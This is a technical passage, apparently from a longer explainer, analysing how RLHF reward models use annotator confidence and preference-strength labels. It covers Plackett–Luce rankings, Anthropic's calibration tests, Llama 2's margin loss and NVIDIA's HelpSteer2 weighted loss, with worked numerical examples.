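This result is plausible because unsure picks still carry some information and help set the size of Δ. A label that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits, roughly a tenth of the 0.28 bits in a label that is right 80% of the time. When two kinds of summary are nearly equal, annotators' picks go both ways, which trains the reward model to keep the scores close. If a developer keeps only the confident picks, the remaining data make annotators look more one-sided than they are.

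Collecting more labels per pair was a more expensive way to reduce noise. A majority vote of three annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one annotator. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so collecting three labels per pair on a third as many pairs would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points, before any gain from cleaner labels.

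Researchers still ask annotators how confident they are, but disagree about whether to filter comparisons by the answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) argues that stated confidence can be noisy or incomplete. Its method estimates each comparison's reliability partly from agreement between annotators, and gives inconsistent comparisons less weight instead of deleting them. This fits better with the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, who found that weak labels still had some value.

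### Rankings of four to nine outputs

For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, OpenAI asked annotators to rank longer lists of four to nine outputs per prompt (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. With about 33,000 training prompts, this produced several hundred thousand comparisons, and annotators read much less than if they had judged each pair separately.

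The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine outputs are not independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, A must rank above C. Nine outputs can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent binary choices could carry. One mistake can also affect several pairs, since an annotator who misses a serious error and ranks the worst output first gets all eight pairs containing that output wrong.

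Because of this dependence, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The same output could appear in up to eight separate updates. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, so the reward model scored each output only once, and the loss was the average of −log σ(Δ) over the prompt's pairs. The change saved computation and greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also gave every prompt the same total weight, whereas a prompt with nine outputs had previously counted six times as much as one with four.

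Processing the pairs together doesn't make them independent, however, and the annotator who misses the serious error still supplies eight wrong pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues used an interface that encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but they dropped tied pairs from training. They also had annotators rate each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 before ranking them. The difference between two ratings could have roughly measured preference strength, but the loss used only the ranking.

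The number of places between two outputs depends on what else is in the list, so it can't replace those ratings. Suppose an annotator ranks five answers to a medical question. The first four are correct and differ only in wording, and the fifth recommends a dangerous dose. The first and fourth answers are three places apart but almost equally good, while the fifth is far worse than the fourth despite being only one place below it. Adding two more correct answers could push the first and fourth further apart without changing either. Even in a long list of randomly chosen outputs, the number of places between two answers shows only what share of outputs falls between them, and that share can be large when the difference in quality is small.

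### The Plackett–Luce model

A developer can avoid splitting a ranking into pairs by modeling it as a whole. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the annotator picks the best output from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If r₁ is the reward of the output ranked first, r₂ of the one ranked second, and so on down to r_K, then

P(ranking) = ∏ₖ₌₁ᴷ⁻¹ exp(rₖ) / [exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)]

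Suppose three outputs have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The first ranks first with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67, and the second then beats the third with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 1) = 0.73. The probability of the full ranking is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With only two outputs, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. If the annotator picks only the best of four outputs, as in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the probability is just the first factor, and their loss is its negative logarithm.

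For three equally good outputs, Plackett–Luce gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/6. A model that treats the three pairwise comparisons as independent coin flips gives each ranking a probability of 1/8. The remaining 1/4 goes to circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which a ranking cannot produce.

One weakness of Plackett–Luce is that it assumes the odds between two outputs don't depend on the other options. Suppose annotators are evenly divided between a formal letter and a friendly one. If the list also includes a near copy of the friendly letter, the formal letter should still come first about half the time, and the two friendly ones should split the other half. But a model with three equal rewards predicts that the formal letter will come first only a third of the time. Near copies are common when one language model writes all the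 outputs. Like Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce can't distinguish a strong preference from a reliable one.

The pairwise loss is still used, but no answer format has become standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that current projects make very different choices about how annotators answer, how to validate the answers and how to combine them. The projects' technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all.

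### Strength labels at Anthropic

Anthropic asked annotators directly about preference strength in its first large project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Annotators chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn, using a row of buttons to show how strongly they preferred one over the other. In one version of the task, they chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful response.

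Bai and colleagues made almost no use of this information in training. They removed comparisons with the weakest strength label and treated the rest as equally weighted binary choices. The instructions told annotators to press a button near the middle if two responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, so the weakest label partly served as a tie. But it was also the natural label for a small, clear advantage, such as the absence of a spelling mistake. Dropping these comparisons therefore removed some reliable preferences along with the ties.

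Removing weak preferences can also exaggerate reward differences. Suppose annotators prefer A-type responses to B-type ones in 70 of 100 comparisons, and give the weakest label to 40 of the 100, of which A wins 22. If those 40 are removed, A wins 48 of the remaining 60, or 80%. The best-fitting reward difference rises from 0.85 to 1.39, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

### Calibration from binary choices

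Bai and colleagues then tested whether differences in reward score predicted annotators' choices. They set aside 35% of the comparisons, grouped them by the score difference Δ, and counted how often annotators had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a calibrated reward model, these proportions follow the curve σ(Δ).

The reward model trained and tested only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. The one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident: the higher-scoring response won somewhat more often than the scores implied. Thousands of binary choices, most of them on pairs that only one person judged, were therefore enough to learn accurate win rates for new pairs. A method that converts confidence ratings into soft labels has to improve on this result.

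The held-out comparisons also excluded pairs with the weakest label, so the result doesn't show how well the scores predict choices between nearly equal responses. The result measures only how well the scores predict the choices of Anthropic's annotators, who agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. A reward model can predict those choices accurately and still reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

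The scores became less reliable outside the range of the training data. In one test that Anthropic's researchers wrote, the reward model scored a confident answer about US presidential elections that contained subtle factual errors well above an honest admission of ignorance. During reinforcement learning, annotators did not prefer the improved models at the rates the scores predicted. Bai and colleagues attributed much of the mismatch to the change in the kind of responses being scored, and collected new comparisons of responses from the improved models to reduce it.

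Huang and colleagues also found weaker calibration with the Reddit summaries. Accuracy rose with the score difference but did not follow the curve well. They suspected the cause was the validation set, which had 241 different pairings of summary sources, compared with 47 in the training set. Good calibration on one dataset therefore does not guarantee good calibration on another.

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model can get preference strengths wrong, as in the earlier example of the spelling mistake and the hidden flaw. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had no good reason to use the score itself as the reward, and suggested that penalizing bad behavior more heavily might be better. To show that strength labels help a reward model get strengths right, a developer needs a test that measures how much outputs matter to people, not just how many choices the model predicts correctly.

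## Llama 2 and Llama 3: a margin for each strength label

In 2023 Meta built strength labels into the loss that trains the reward model, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and compares it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Meta dropped the method a year later for Llama 3.

### Four labels and no tie

Meta asked annotators to write a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and pick one. Annotators then rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". They judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

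Like Anthropic's, the weakest label mixes strength with confidence, because it covers both small, clear advantages and pairs where the annotator couldn't tell which response was better. Annotators had to pick a winner, so the label also included ties, which were probably common. When Meta later compared its finished 70-billion-parameter model with ChatGPT on a scale that included "about the same", 31.5% of the comparisons were ties.

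### The loss and its gradient

Meta subtracted a margin term m, which depends on the label, from the reward difference Δ in the ordinary loss:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both sets space the labels equally, which treats an ordinal scale as an interval scale. Each large margin is three times the corresponding small one, so comparing the two sets tests the overall size of the margins but not their spacing.

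Each training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ − m). The table gives this value for several reward differences.

| Current Δ | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

When the reward model has the order badly wrong, the margin hardly matters, because the push is already close to its maximum of 1. The margin mainly affects pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. If the chosen response leads by 3, a margin of 3 makes the push about ten times as strong. The reward model therefore keeps learning from one-sided pairs, which teach it almost nothing under the ordinary loss. (Multiplying the loss by a number, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, strengthens the push by the same factor at every Δ.)

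The loss keeps falling as the reward difference Δ grows past the margin m, from 0.69 at Δ = m to 0.13 at Δ = m + 2. It therefore doesn't penalize a pair labeled "slightly better", with a margin of 1, for ending up with a difference of 5. The label only weakens the push toward a large difference, and the loss never uses it as evidence that the difference is small. Even the weakest label, with m = 0, keeps pushing the scores apart, whereas the 50/50 target that Christiano and colleagues used for ties would have pulled them together.

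"Margin" can also mean a weight on the loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "Bradley–Terry loss with margin" in which a number (1, 3 or 10) multiplies the loss and leaves Δ unchanged. The results for Llama 2's loss don't carry over to methods of this kind.

### An average gain of half a point

Touvron and colleagues tested the margins by training helpfulness reward models with and without them, then measuring how often each model scored the annotators' chosen response higher.

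| Accuracy by label | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Both sets of margins raised average accuracy by about half a point. The gain was largest on "significantly better" pairs, at 1.3 points with the small margins and 1.6 with the large ones. On pairs with the weakest label, the large margins gave slightly lower accuracy than no margin.

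Much of the gain doesn't show in the averages because strong labels were uncommon. An average of 62.5% implies that fewer than a third of the test pairs had the strongest label. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. This is reasonable, since a reward model that misranks such a pair gives the much worse response the higher score.

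Meta gave no error bars. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, so the helpfulness test set probably had no more than 14,000, which would give each average a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The error in the difference between two models is probably smaller, because they were tested on the same comparisons, but retraining a model could also change its accuracy by a few tenths of a point. The gain on "significantly better" pairs, which have the largest margin in the loss, is more convincing than the average gain.

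Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the margins brought the reward differences closer to the strength of people's preferences, although that was the reason for adding them.

### What the margin does to predicted win rates

The Bradley–Terry win probabilities for A and B, σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ), add up to 1. The margin loss replaces them with σ(Δ − m) and σ(−Δ − m), which add up to less than 1 whenever m is positive. With equal scores and a margin of 3, each is about 0.05, so they add up to about 0.1. The loss is therefore not a likelihood, because these values can't be the probabilities of the annotator's two choices. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers have to set margins by hand, without a model of how people assign strength labels.

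The formula does have a proper use in statistics. In 1967 P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties by giving A a winning probability of σ(Δ − m) and B one of σ(−Δ − m), with the remaining probability going to a tie. Their m is the same for every pair, and the tied comparisons in the data keep the scores from spreading too far apart. Meta's annotators couldn't report a tie, and Meta's m depended on the strength label they gave after choosing a response.

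To see the effect on calibration, suppose many annotators judge the same pair. Of these, 80% prefer A, and everyone gives the same strength label whichever response they prefer. The average loss is

−0.8 log σ(Δ − m) − 0.2 log σ(−Δ − m)

Let x = e^Δ be the odds that the reward model assigns to A, and let k be the ratio of the majority to the minority, which is 4 here. The loss is lowest when

x² − (k − 1)eᵐx − k = 0

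Solving this for different margins gives the following predictions. The true win rate is 80% in every row.

| Margin m | Fitted odds x | Reward difference Δ | Predicted win rate σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 1 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 2 | 22.3 | 3.1 | 96% |
| 3 | 60.3 | 4.1 | 98% |

If annotators split evenly, the fitted reward difference is zero for any margin. But a small majority can produce a large difference. When 55% prefer A and everyone says "significantly better", a margin of 3 raises the predicted win rate to 83%. A divisive political question could easily produce such labels, and the reward model would then predict a clear win for one answer even though annotators were almost evenly split.

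For larger margins, the solution is close to Δ = m + ln(k − 1), so the reward difference is roughly the sum of a term for strength and a term for agreement. In the earlier example, the ordinary loss gave reward differences of 4.6 for the spelling mistake in the summary and 1.7 for the hidden flaw in the plan, although the true strengths were 0.5 and 2. With Meta's large margins, and the labels "slightly better" for the summary and "significantly better" for the plan, the differences become 5.6 and 4.4. The margin brings the two much closer, but the spelling mistake still has the larger difference.

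A developer can't recover the true win rates by mapping each reward difference to a new probability. A difference of 2.2 can come from a pair with 80% agreement and a margin of 1, or from a pair with 90% agreement and no margin. New outputs have no strength label to distinguish the two cases. The reward difference therefore no longer measures confidence, and it doesn't measure strength cleanly either.

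### Ordering against calibration

A defender of the margin could reply that developers don't need true win rates, because they use a reward model to find and reinforce better responses. For that, the model has to rank responses correctly and clearly separate good ones from bad ones.

This defense works well for most of Llama 2's training. Meta's early versions relied on rejection sampling, in which the language model generates several responses to a prompt and is then trained on the one the reward model scores highest. Inflating the scores doesn't change which response ranks first, so calibration makes no difference.

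In the last stage Meta added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that does use the size of the scores. Touvron and colleagues plotted the scores of the test responses and found that the margin had split them into a high group and a low group, and that larger margins made the split more pronounced. They warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards, and recommended future work on reward calibration.

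How serious the split was depends on which scale the plot uses. Touvron and colleagues often report reward scores on a scale from 0 to 1, after passing the raw scores through the logistic function. If the plot uses that scale, two peaks can appear merely because the raw scores have spread out. Normally distributed raw scores centered on zero form two peaks, one toward 0 and one toward 1, once their standard deviation exceeds about 1.4. Before running PPO, Meta converted the scores back to the raw scale and whitened them (shifted and rescaled them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), which would have undone a uniform stretch.

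Whitening would have preserved a real split of the raw scores into two groups. For example, four responses might have raw scores of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 without a margin, and −4, −3.5, 3.5 and 4 with one. The order is the same, but after whitening, the difference between the two best responses is 0.89 without the margin and only 0.13 with it. During PPO, the reward would then increase a lot when a bad response became a good one, but only a little when a good response became better.

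Meta also used the absolute level of the safety reward model's score. If a response scored below 0.15, training used that score in place of the helpfulness score. Meta chose the cutoff by checking how well it identified unsafe responses in test data, so the scores didn't need to be calibrated. But changing the margins would shift the scores, and Meta would have to set the cutoff again.

Touvron and colleagues describe their reward models as well calibrated with human preferences, but they use the term in a different sense. Three annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, and the average reward score rose with the rating. This supports the claim that the scores put responses in a sensible order, but a score can rise steadily with quality and still predict a 98% win rate where the true rate is 80%.

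### Weaker labels as the models improved

Over the 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply, and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the models improving, since annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses.

"Negligibly better" could therefore often have meant that both responses were poor early in the project, and that both were excellent later. The meaning of "significantly better" may have changed too. If annotators judge a difference against the differences they usually see, a flaw that seemed minor among bad responses could seem serious among good ones. They can't have adjusted completely, or the shares of the labels would have stayed about the same, although Meta also asked for harder prompts and hired more annotators over time. A fixed margin of 3 assumes that "significantly better"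 meant the same difference in every batch, and nobody appears to have checked this.

The drift toward weaker preferences also limited the margin's effect, because the weakest label had a margin of zero. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the last four supplied 55% of the data, so most labels came from the period when weak preferences were most common.

### Llama 3 drops the margin

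For Llama 3, Meta's researchers kept the Llama 2 training objective but removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling", without any figures. Annotators still chose among four strength labels, but the weakest was now called "marginally better". Meta used only pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better" to train the reward model and to train the language model, now with DPO.

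The reason Meta gave is plausible. A margin mostly increases the training signal from pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. With enough data, the reward model may rank clearly different responses correctly without a margin, leaving little room for accuracy to improve. The filter could also have made the margin less useful, if Meta applied both together. With the two weaker labels removed, every remaining pair has a large margin of either 3 or 2. A margin that varies so little mainly widens the gaps between scores and contains little information about strength.

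Filtering uses the strength label much more crudely than the margin did, because it treats "better" and "significantly better" pairs the same and drops "slightly better" ones. It doesn't restore calibration either, since it can exaggerate reward differences, as Anthropic's removal of its weakest labels can. It also discards small but reliable preferences. If Llama 3's labels drifted as Llama 2's had, Meta would have discarded a growing share of its annotations as its models improved.

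Meta partly compensated by adding a step in which annotators could improve the response they had chosen, by editing it themselves or giving the model feedback. This produced a third response, which Meta ranked above the chosen one. When both original responses are good, an edited version can create a clear difference that the original pair lacks.

### Other tests of margins

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, tested Llama 2's loss on Anthropic's data. They had GPT-4 assign one of four strength labels to each comparison in part of the dataset and used the labels to set the margins. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on comparisons that GPT-4 had labeled, and from 60.8% to 61.7% on Anthropic's test set. These gains are somewhat larger than Meta's, but the reward models were weak compared with one that Qin and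 colleagues based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which reached 71.7% on the same test set. The results fit the idea that margins help most when a reward model still makes many mistakes.

Qin and colleagues also treat wider reward differences as a sign that a reward model distinguishes responses better. This is weak evidence when the model is trained with a margin loss, because the loss is designed to widen the differences. They then proposed a margin that uses no strength labels from annotators. It equals the average reward difference in the current batch of training pairs, so it grows as training widens the differences. It applies only to pairs whose difference is below that average.

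The broadest comparison of losses is in *Skywork-Reward*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about 82,000 pairs with each of eight losses, and tested each version on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Loss | How it differs from plain Bradley–Terry | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | – | 93.8% |
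| Bradley–Terry with temperature | Divides Δ by a constant | 93.7% |
| Focal | Gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks confidently | 93.6% |
| Focal with penalty | Does the same, but only for correctly ranked pairs | 93.4% |
| Hinge | Stops pushing once Δ reaches m | 93.3% |
| Tempered log | Changes the curve of the logarithm | 92.9% |
| Margin mean squared error | Pulls Δ towards exactly m | 92.3% |
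| Cross-entropy | Classifies each response separately as chosen or rejected | 87.6% |

Plain Bradley–Terry scored highest, although its lead over the next few losses is too small to mean much. RewardBench has about 3,000 comparisons, which gives each average a standard error of roughly half a point. Some of the training prompts also overlapped with RewardBench, but that applied to all eight losses.

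The comparison shows a risk of giving the reward difference a specific target. The squared-error loss pulls every pair towards the same difference, whether the rejected response has a typo or a dangerous mistake. Its accuracy on ordinary chat was 90.2%, compared with 95.8% for Bradley–Terry, but it was slightly more accurate on safety and reasoning. The comparison doesn't show whether Llama 2's method works, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues used the same m for all pairs and no strength labels.

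In 2026 Afsharrad and colleagues tested margins that did depend on human strength labels. They trained three language models on each of two NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and evaluated them on two benchmarks, for 12 comparisons in total. Among the three established ways of using the labels, the margin loss did best in four comparisons, multiplying the loss in five and soft labels in three, so no method was clearly ahead. The results don't show whether these methods beat ignoring the labels, because the main tables have no row for plain Bradley–Terry.

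Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether reward differences could predict strength labels, which Meta's experiment did not test. They took a reward model trained with margins and fitted cutoffs that turned its reward differences into the seven possible labels. On 448 new pairs, the predicted label was exactly right for 16.1% and within one level for 48.7%. Always guessing the most common of seven labels would be exactly right at least 14.3% of the time, so the margin-trained differences appear to contain very little information about strength. But the same procedure was exactly right only 10.9% of the time for a reward model trained with the multiplied loss, which is worse than guessing the most common label. The fitted cutoffs may therefore have been poor, in which case the test understates how much information the reward differences contain.

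## HelpSteer2-Preference: strength as a weight on each comparison

A developer can also use strength labels to decide how much each comparison counts in training. NVIDIA did this in 2024 with a dataset in which annotators rated each of two outputs and also chose between them. Because the ratings and choices cover the same prompts and outputs, NVIDIA could compare training on one with training on the other.

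### Ratings first, then a forced choice

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States judged pairs of responses to some 10,700 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three annotators judged each pair, and NVIDIA added two more if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each annotator rated the two responses one after the other, so the ratings were not fully independent of the comparison.

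*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons to the ratings. After rating the responses, annotators had to choose the better one and say whether it was "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They could reject both responses as invalid, but they couldn't report a tie. The guidelines reserved "slightly better" for responses that were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, and gave a correct response paired with an incorrect one as an example of "much better". Annotators who saw no other difference had to prefer the shorter response.

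### How selection raises agreement

NVIDIA coded the labels from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), without a zero, and reduced them to one label per pair:

1. It kept the three most similar of the three to five labels.
2. It dropped the pair if those three labels were more than two points apart, which removed 10% of the pairs.
3. It averaged the three labels and rounded the result to a whole number.
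4. It excluded the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero.

For example, the three most similar labels among −3, −1, 2 and 3 are −1, 2 and 3. They span four points, so NVIDIA dropped such pairs. The labels −1, −1 and 1 pass the second step, but their average rounds to zero, so it dropped those pairs too. This left 7,118 pairs.

NVIDIA measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the average squared difference between two annotators' labels with the average expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The last column of the table gives the kappa that the same rules would produce if three annotators chose among the six options at random.

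| Stage | NVIDIA's labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 | 0 |
| After selecting similar labels and dropping widely spread pairs | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| After excluding averages of zero | 0.878 | 0.86 |

The high final figures therefore come mostly from the selection. NVIDIA's labels were clearly not random, since the raw kappa of 0.489 is well above zero and 90% of pairs passed the second step, whereas 28% would pass with three random labels. But the raw kappa is a better guide than the final figures to how reliably annotators judge strength.

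Extra annotators also make the second step easier to pass. At least three of any five labels favor the same response, and labels that favor the same response are never more than two points apart. A pair with five labels therefore always passes, however much the annotators disagree.

The only opposing labels that can pass the second step together are −1 and 1, and any three labels that mix the two average to zero after rounding. So in every pair with three selected labels that NVIDIA used for training, those labels agree on the direction. The dataset does not record annotators who preferred the other response.

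### Separate ratings and direct preferences

The overall preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. The ratings differed by one point in 58.0% of the slight preferences and by three or four points in 93.4% of the strongest ones. The ratings therefore contain most of the information about preference strength.

When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that a direct comparison can separate responses that a five-point rating cannot. The figure overstates the evidence for this, because annotators had to choose a side. Three annotators choosing at random would all pick the same response 25% of the time, and among five, at least three always pick the same one. The instruction to prefer the shorter of two tied responses could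 also produce agreement without any real preference.

A training experiment gives better evidence for the comparisons. NVIDIA trained one language model with DPO on the direct preferences and another on preferences inferred from the ratings. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, the model trained on direct preferences scored 40.4 (standard error 1.7) and the other scored 32.6 (standard error 1.4). The starting model scored 38.1, so training on the inferred preferences made it worse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that people apply different expectations when they rate responses one at a time.

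### The scaled loss

To use the strength labels, NVIDIA multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by the label's size:

loss = −m log σ(Δ)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The result is the same as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data.

Each training step pushes the scores apart in proportion to m(1 − σ(Δ)). Llama 2's margin loss subtracts m from Δ, so its push is proportional to 1 − σ(Δ − m). The table compares the two pushes for a pair labeled "much better".

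| Current Δ | Plain loss | Margin loss, m = 3 | Scaled loss, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The scaled loss changes the reward model most when it ranks a "much better" pair wrongly, and has little effect once the order is clearly right. The margin loss keeps widening the score gap on pairs that are already in order, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues argue could move a reward model away from correct predictions. They also treat the strength label as a sign of reliability, expecting the scaled loss to be more robust to errors because annotators probably make fewer mistakes when one response is much better.

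The scaled loss also distorts win rates less. If 80% of annotators prefer A and everyone says their choice is "much better", every term in the loss has the same weight, and the best-fitting win probability for A remains 80%. A loss with a margin of 3 would raise it to 98%.

For the same reason, the weight does not make the reward difference a measure of strength. Suppose annotators label every pair of the earlier summaries, which differ by a spelling mistake, "slightly better" and every pair of plans, which differ by a hidden flaw, "much better", whichever output they choose. The weights cancel within each kind of pair, so the best-fitting differences are still 4.6 for the spelling mistake and 1.7 for the flaw. In practice, NVIDIA trained for only one pass through the data because further passes overfitted. In that time, the reward differences for heavily weighted pairs move closer to their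 best-fitting values, so the scores do reflect some strength, but how much depends on when training stops.

### The matched comparison

NVIDIA also trained a regression reward model, which learns to predict a response's helpfulness rating by minimizing squared error. Its scores have a fixed meaning, from 0 for an unhelpful response to 4 for a perfectly helpful one, and the difference between two scores directly estimates the strength of a preference. This treats the steps between ratings as equal. But the model does not infer strength from win rates, so it can learn that a hidden flaw lowers the rating by two points and a spelling mistake by half a point, if annotators notice the flaw.

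All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. NVIDIA trained some directly on the comparisons and others on the ratings first. These are their average accuracies on RewardBench:

| Loss | Trained directly | Started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | – |

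The scaled loss did best among the Bradley–Terry losses in both columns, and combining ratings with comparisons did better than using either alone. When NVIDIA replaced the direct comparisons in the best model with ones inferred from the ratings, accuracy fell to 92.9%. Training with the plain or margin loss did not improve on the regression model it started from.

These gaps are too small to establish a ranking, since RewardBench averages have a standard error of roughly half a point. For each loss, NVIDIA used RewardBench itself to pick the best of up to 12 candidates (four checkpoints at each of three learning rates) and reported that model's score. It did not repeat the training with different random seeds. Removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench, less than half a percent of the data, lowered the best model's score from 93.7% to 93.3%. The ranking also varied by category.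 With direct training, the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher than the plain loss on difficult chat comparisons but 1.9 points lower on reasoning.

The advantage almost disappeared when NVIDIA used the same three losses in DPO. The plain, margin and scaled versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with 95% confidence intervals of nearly three points either way. All three scored below the starting model's 55.7. The scaled version scored highest on MT-Bench, with 8.74 out of 10 against 8.66 and 8.58, but NVIDIA had used that benchmark to choose checkpoints.

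Independent experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues give the scaled loss mixed support. It beat the margin loss in five of six comparisons on RewardBench, but in only two of six on RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtler errors. The gaps reached five points in either direction, which suggests that the base model, tuning and chance mattered at least as much as the loss.

### When intensity outvotes a majority

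The weights no longer cancel when the annotators on one side feel more strongly than those on the other. Suppose that on a certain kind of pair, 60% of annotators find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. The average scaled loss is

−0.6 × 1 × log σ(Δ) − 0.4 × 3 × log σ(−Δ)

The loss is lowest when the predicted win probability of A is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or 1/3. The reward model then scores B 0.69 higher than A, although most annotators prefer A. Plain Bradley–Terry would score A higher by 0.41, and the margin loss with margins of 1 and 3 would do so by 0.40. Regression can also reverse the majority's preference. If the majority rated A one point higher than B and the minority rated B three points higher than A, A's average rating would be 0.6 points below B's.

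If the labels measure strength correctly, it is better for B to win, because out of 100 people, 60 lose one unit each and 40 gain three, a net gain of 60 units. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, an annotator who says "slightly better" should have found no difference in correctness, whereas one who says "much better" may have found a serious error that the others missed. If so, the minority is better informed, which is another reason for B to win.

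The weights of 1 and 3 are open to objection because NVIDIA did not measure how much stronger a preference "much better" expresses than "slightly better". B overtakes A only if "much better" has more than 1.5 times the weight of "slightly better", so with weights of 1 and 1.4, A would stay ahead. Even if the weights were right on average, annotators who habitually use strong words would get more influence than those who don't. An annotator who confidently misreads a response would also count three times as much as a careful one with a mild preference. And the fitted probability of 1/3 is wrong as a forecast of what the next annotator will choose.

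The case for intensity is also weaker when people disagree about taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those for pairs that NVIDIA had dropped. In 15% of all pairs, some annotators rated one response at least two points higher while others rated the other response at least two points higher. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of disputed pairs by hand and often found more than one cause. Length played a part in 44%, formatting in 32% and errors in only 24%. When some users want a short answer and others a detailed one, neither group is mistaken, and a single score for each response will misrepresent what one group prefers.

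Averaging the ratings obscures such disputes in the reward model's training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained a regression model on averaged ratings, it predicted a gap of 1.57 points between the two responses when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite responses. Reinforcement learning would therefore push toward one response almost as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree.

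NVIDIA's pipeline applies both principles. Suppose three annotators label a pair −1 and two label it 3. The average of all five is 0.6, which rounds to a slight win for Response 2. But NVIDIA keeps only the three most similar labels, which discards the two strong preferences and makes Response 1 the winner. The majority usually decides each pair in this way. The scaled loss then gives pairs with stronger preferences more weight in training, so a few strong preferences against a feature can outweigh many weak preferences for it.

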